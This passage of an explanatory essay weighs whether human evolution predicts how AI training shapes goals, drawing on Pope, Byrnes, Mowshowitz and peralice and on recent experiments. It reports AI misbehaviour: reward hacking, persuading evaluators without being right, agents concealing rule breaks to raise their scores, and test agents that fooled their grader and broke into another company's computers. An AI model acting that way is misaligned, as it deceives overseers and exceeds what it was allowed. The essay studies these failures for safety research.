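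He says that in other species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. If a brain makes two small updates a second, it makes over a billion in a twenty-year generation, while selection changes the species' genes only slightly. Once people could pass on even a ten-thousandth of what they had learned, culture would have advanced about 100,000 times faster than genes. On this account, progress sped up because people began passing on what they learned, not because individual brains suddenly became much better.

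Pope thinks AI developers have no such reserve to release. They put most of their computing power into one long training run instead of starting millions of small learners and deleting each one. To repeat evolution's pattern, they would have to build an inner learner whose objective left out human values, give it about a billion times more optimisation than the outer process, and leave it unsupervised. Researchers have tried training with an inner and an outer loop. One method used 10 to 40 times as much computing in the inner loop as in the outer one, but later work removed almost all of the inner loop and got about the same performance.

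He accepts that progress could become very fast if AIs did AI research or gathered their own training data. But he expects these changes to be less abrupt than the arrival of culture, and thinks developers could experiment as they went. He lists eight techniques for getting models to behave well and eleven recent improvements in capability, and doubts that any of the 88 combinations would go catastrophically wrong. He is more worried about models that choose their own training data, because a model's values depend more on its data than on its design.

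In his *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects that these two routes closely resemble culture. AIs that improve AI training are like people who work out how to teach others, and AIs that look for useful data are like parents who choose what their children learn. An AI that matched a human researcher would also work faster and run as many copies. He adds that the 88 combinations all involve models of similar ability, whereas the worry is that the techniques will fail on much more capable ones.

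Mowshowitz is right that this could be fast enough to count as a sharp left turn. But his best reason is based on what AI researchers do, and it would be just as strong if human abilities had grown slowly.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain and AI safety, has a different objection in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*: passing ideas on is only part of what makes culture powerful. People also have to come up with new ideas, pick out the good ones and keep building on them. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, though nobody gave them any new data. Byrnes thought that the AI systems publicly available when he wrote could not do all of this to any significant degree, and that a later system that could might improve very quickly.

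Pope answered an earlier version of this objection in the comments on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. He argued that a system can teach itself wherever it is better at recognising good work than at producing it, because it can make many attempts and train on the best. Byrnes thinks this underrates human judgement, which improves with practice even when no one supplies the right answers. Another commenter suggested that AIs might get a second boost, like the scientific revolution, once they understand enough to make much better use of everything they have read.

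Pope's conclusion that we can ignore evolution when forecasting AI progress also depends on knowing why human abilities grew so fast, and we don't know this well enough. Many young animals learn by watching their parents, so our ancestors probably could pass on some of what they learned long before this growth began. The decisive change may have been in how much they could pass on, as Pope says, or ideas may have begun to spread and improve through a kind of selection of their own. In the second case, a small change could have set off a large one, and we don't know what the equivalent in AI would be.

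### What in the human case corresponds to training?

Pope also rejects the human case as evidence about goals. A modern child's brain is much like a forager child's but learns from different experiences, so the two adults are the products of separate training runs. If one grew up with ice cream and the other with honey, the difference in their tastes tells us little about how either would behave in a new environment. The evolution argument compares an AI to a species that behaved well in its ancestral environment and then differently in a modern one, but no individual forager was trained in the first environment and then moved to the second.

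However, some of the change did happen within single lives, as when women who had grown up before the contraceptive pill existed began taking it as adults. Mowshowitz adds that Pope's point isn't reassuring even if it is correct. If the outcome depends so heavily on each run's data and conditions, developers who keep changing both have no reason to expect the same good result every time.

Byrnes agrees with Pope that selection is a poor match for training, and prefers to compare training to how a person learns within one lifetime. In that comparison, the genome corresponds to the code developers write before training starts, the adult to the trained model, and evolution at most to an automated search for good settings in that code.

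In this comparison the training objective is the set of rewards built into the brain, such as the pleasure of sweetness or relief from pain, rather than fitness. People come to value many things that reward them, including food and friends, but they don't simply pursue reward. Byrnes, for example, says he has no desire to take cocaine. He does think, though, that over the generations technology has drifted towards things that satisfy our inborn drives more directly, such as ice cream, video games and virtual friends. An AI that resembled people in this respect would have goals related to what its developers had rewarded, but the developers could not predict those goals in detail.

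He illustrates how even a careful designer might be surprised with a demigod called Ev, who designed humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to have high inclusive fitness. She gave them a liking for sweet food, a dislike of pain and so on, tested them in Africa until they behaved as she wanted, and left. When she returns in 2025, people are taking one drug to suppress the hunger she gave them and another to prevent pregnancy, and exploring imaginary landscapes at home. Her tests didn't include options that people had yet to invent. An AI that could invent new technology would also create situations its developers had never tested.

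AI training can also be compared to selective breeding, because developers decide which trait they want, as Sotala did when he imagined breeding moths. A farmer can watch how each sheepdog works and breed from the best, which produces dogs that are very good at herding sheep. But breeders produced this behaviour by modifying a predator's urge to stalk and chase, and a bored collie may try to round up children or cars. If AI training is like breeding, developers will get the behaviour they can see and select for, but it may come from whatever motive was easiest to adapt.

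| What training is compared to | What the trained AI is compared to | What this suggests about its goals |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | People in modern conditions | Things that used to go with a high score, which may later lead to low ones |
| One person's learning | An adult | Things related to what was rewarded, but hard to predict in detail |
| Selective breeding | A domestic animal | Whatever motive most easily produced the behaviour the developers looked for |

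Lifetime learning works the most like AI training, because brains and neural networks both learn through a huge number of small changes to their connections, while natural selection and breeding can change only the genome. But this comparison is imperfect too, because a brain's rewards are fairly crude signals, and developers can reward a model for behaviour as specific as admitting that it doesn't know an answer.

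These comparisons are about how one AI gets its goals. A separate claim is that AI systems themselves undergo natural selection, as different lines of models compete for computing power and customers and the successful ones give rise to more. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models this competition. An AI lineage that helps people gives up resources it could have used to copy itself, and if the benefits reach everybody, its rivals gain as much as it does. Selection can still favour helpfulness if many copies tend to fail together and people restore mainly those that have helped them. This advantage disappears if people can't tell which systems have helped or if the systems learn to restore themselves. The model doesn't depend on whether any AI wants to survive. Its conclusions are about which systems become common, not how training shapes any one of them,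 so they could hold even if the evolution argument failed.

### Can developers do better than selection did?

Natural selection's greatest handicap was that it could not intervene when a child was learning things that would reduce her fitness. AI developers can choose the objective and the data, examine the network, test it in simulated situations, and retrain it if they dislike the result. They can also score a model's answers within seconds, whereas the number of descendants a child would leave became clear only decades later.

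Byrnes accepts that these are important differences. He thinks supervising an AI while it works would help more than testing it beforehand, because a system that keeps learning will meet situations no test covered. He says he has seen a great deal of human behaviour and is still very unsure what humanity will be like in the future. But people can supervise an AI closely only if they can follow what it is doing, which will be difficult if it works much faster than they do.

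These advantages also help only if developers use them. Pope compares evolution to a carmaker whose cars explode because it fits landmines as hubcaps, and says other carmakers have nothing to learn from it. Mowshowitz replies that if the maker of the world's best cars had done this, it would be relevant to whether we should trust companies with dangerous products. His reply works for a company but not for evolution, which doesn't make judgements. Still, competing AI companies may not take the precautions that Pope assumes they will.

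Even with good tools, developers face a problem that also arises with selection: many internal goals can fit the same training record. Developers can easily narrow down the goals of the AI that learned to reach red doors by building a maze with a blue door. But an AI might also go to doors only because it expects its developers to change it if it doesn't. To distinguish that AI from one that simply aims at doors, they would need a test in which it believed nobody could change it, and a capable AI might realise that they still could.

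Looking inside the network could help, although Pope notes that different network designs need different methods. He is also more optimistic about what training does. Rewarding an action in one situation mainly makes similar actions more likely in similar situations, so a goal that fits the record is not automatically a likely one. This is a good reason to expect models to behave well in situations like those they trained in, but a weaker one when a model has options unlike anything in its training.

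### What trained models have done

Researchers can now train a model and see what it does, instead of relying on comparisons alone. Several early experiments used simple video games. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that learned to collect a coin which was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. In another game, which *Institutional AI* (2026) summarises, agents needed keys to open chests, and in training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents collected all the keys, although half of them were now useless. The agents had learned to treat keys as an end in themselves, much as people want wealth that won't bring them more descendants.

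Language models can make the same kind of mistake. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), models were trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. They learned to go by the position of the answer, and their behaviour also shifted on data they had not trained on. The paper relates this wider shift to earlier studies in which training that looked correct or narrow changed behaviour broadly. MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published one of these studies in November 2025.

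In these cases the training data rewarded the intended behaviour but also fitted a simpler one. Sometimes the scoring is at fault. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but no better at being right. An AI that learned to persuade people would be doing what its training rewarded. Developers who compared it to humans and fitness would look for a gap between the AI's aims and the score, when the actual gap is between the score and what the developers wanted.

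There is also evidence that developers can correct such failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten kinds of misbehaviour and assigned AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to correct them. The ten included deception, flattery, seeking power and reward hacking, which means exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants. For each one, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading earlier research, proposing training methods, trying them on a small model with two to seven billion weights, and sharing the results.

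Chen and colleagues measured success by how much of the distance to a perfect score a method covered:

fraction closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If a model was honest in 40% of cases before training and 70% afterwards, the fraction is 0.3 / 0.6, or one-half. They combined three to five tests for each failure with a geometric mean, so that an agent couldn't offset a bad result on one test with good results on the rest. For example, fractions of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.4. They also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

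For all ten failures, the leading method did better than the untrained model on a further test that the agents never saw. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In longer conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, the best methods helped in almost every case. But when the agents worked towards only one test, the results didn't generalise. We would expect this if there are many ways to do well on a single test without behaving better in general, but fewer ways to do so on several different tests.

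Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas, and the agents' best methods did better on all seven failures that the humans tackled. The comparison favours the agents, because each human idea got one attempt while the agents' result is the best of about 150 scored methods. The agents came up with ideas, used test scores to choose among them and extended one another's code. This is relevant to Byrnes's objection to Pope, because it means AI systems can now do some of what makes culture powerful, at least where a test can measure how good an idea is.

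The agents also sometimes cheated. Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of 1,601 records of the agents' work, in which an agent had, for instance, resubmitted an unchanged method hoping to get a higher score by chance, or concealed that it had broken a rule. The researchers caught these cases partly because they knew what to look for.

The experiment is good evidence that developers can reduce a failure they can measure. For failures that are harder to measure, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that research done by AIs may look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor other AIs notice. Developers would then be confident in a system that was not safe. Better test scores also don't establish what a model aims at, since a model that behaves honestly on every test might do so for any of several reasons.

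### Does this evidence make the comparison unnecessary?

In January 2026 a writer called peralice published *The Evolution Argument Sucks* on the forum LessWrong. Peralice's main claim is that direct evidence about AI should replace the comparison with evolution. If all we know is that most wars have fewer than a million casualties, we can reasonably use this to make a guess about the next war. But it would be absurd to estimate a current war's casualties this way when we have reports from it. According to peralice, broad comparisons may have been a sensible way in 2005 to guess how AIs would turn out. But we can now study how trained models behave in unfamiliar situations, and peralice considers even poor evidence of this kind better than an analogy.

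The essay also argues that the analogy was never good, because selection produces a design for building organisms, while a training run produces an actual AI. Since no genome could reliably specify an adult who aims at fitness, evolution's failure to produce one is very weak evidence about whether we can give an AI an abstract goal by adjusting a network's weights. That failure would be more relevant if developers tried to control an AI's goals only by choosing the network's design and settings before training, which nobody is trying to do.

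Mowshowitz had already given a reason not to dismiss the human case entirely. If people had turned out to pursue fitness consciously, we would surely have found that reassuring about AI, so the fact that they didn't must be at least slightly worrying. Both points can be right, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Someone considers two views equally likely, that training usually gives a system goals far from its objective and that it usually doesn't. On the first view, she thinks it was 99% likely that people would not aim at fitness. On the second, she might say 95% if she believes that a genome could hardly have given them this aim anyway. Learning how humans turned out then raises her confidence in the first view from 50% to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95), or 51%. If she thought that a genome could easily have done it and put the second figure at 50%, her confidence would rise to 66%.

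Such an aim is hard to build into a genome, which makes the smaller change more reasonable. Peralice accepts the weak conclusion that goals can differ from the standard a process selects for, and the coin experiment supports that conclusion without relying on biology.

The example of the war is less convincing for questions about future AI, because experiments on today's models don't directly concern much more capable ones, whereas reports from a war concern that same war. Peralice also points out that chatbots can hold an intelligent conversation with little sign of pursuing goals, which makes comparisons with intelligent animals less useful. That point applies less to agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. Lo and Zhao report that agents in a 2026 test at OpenAI tried to fool the system that graded them and broke into another company's computers. Experiments on current models are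 still a better starting point than human evolution, because future systems will probably have more in common with those models than with a genome.

One reader of the essay thought it unfair to call this "the evolution argument", because evolution is only one piece of evidence for a more general claim. The claim is that when we adjust a very complicated system until it scores well, we can't tell from the score how the system achieves it, so we can't safely predict what it will do in unfamiliar conditions without studying it further. Most of peralice's objections don't apply to this version, because it doesn't depend on genomes or on what people want. But it is a reason to be uncertain about a trained system's goals and to study the system further, not to be confident that the goals will be bad.

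Another reader proposed replacing the comparison with evolution with Byrnes's comparison between training and how a person learns in one lifetime. Brains and language models both learn by prediction, from rewards and from a great deal of language. The reader thought Byrnes's comparison led to different conclusions but was still less relevant than experiments on language models.
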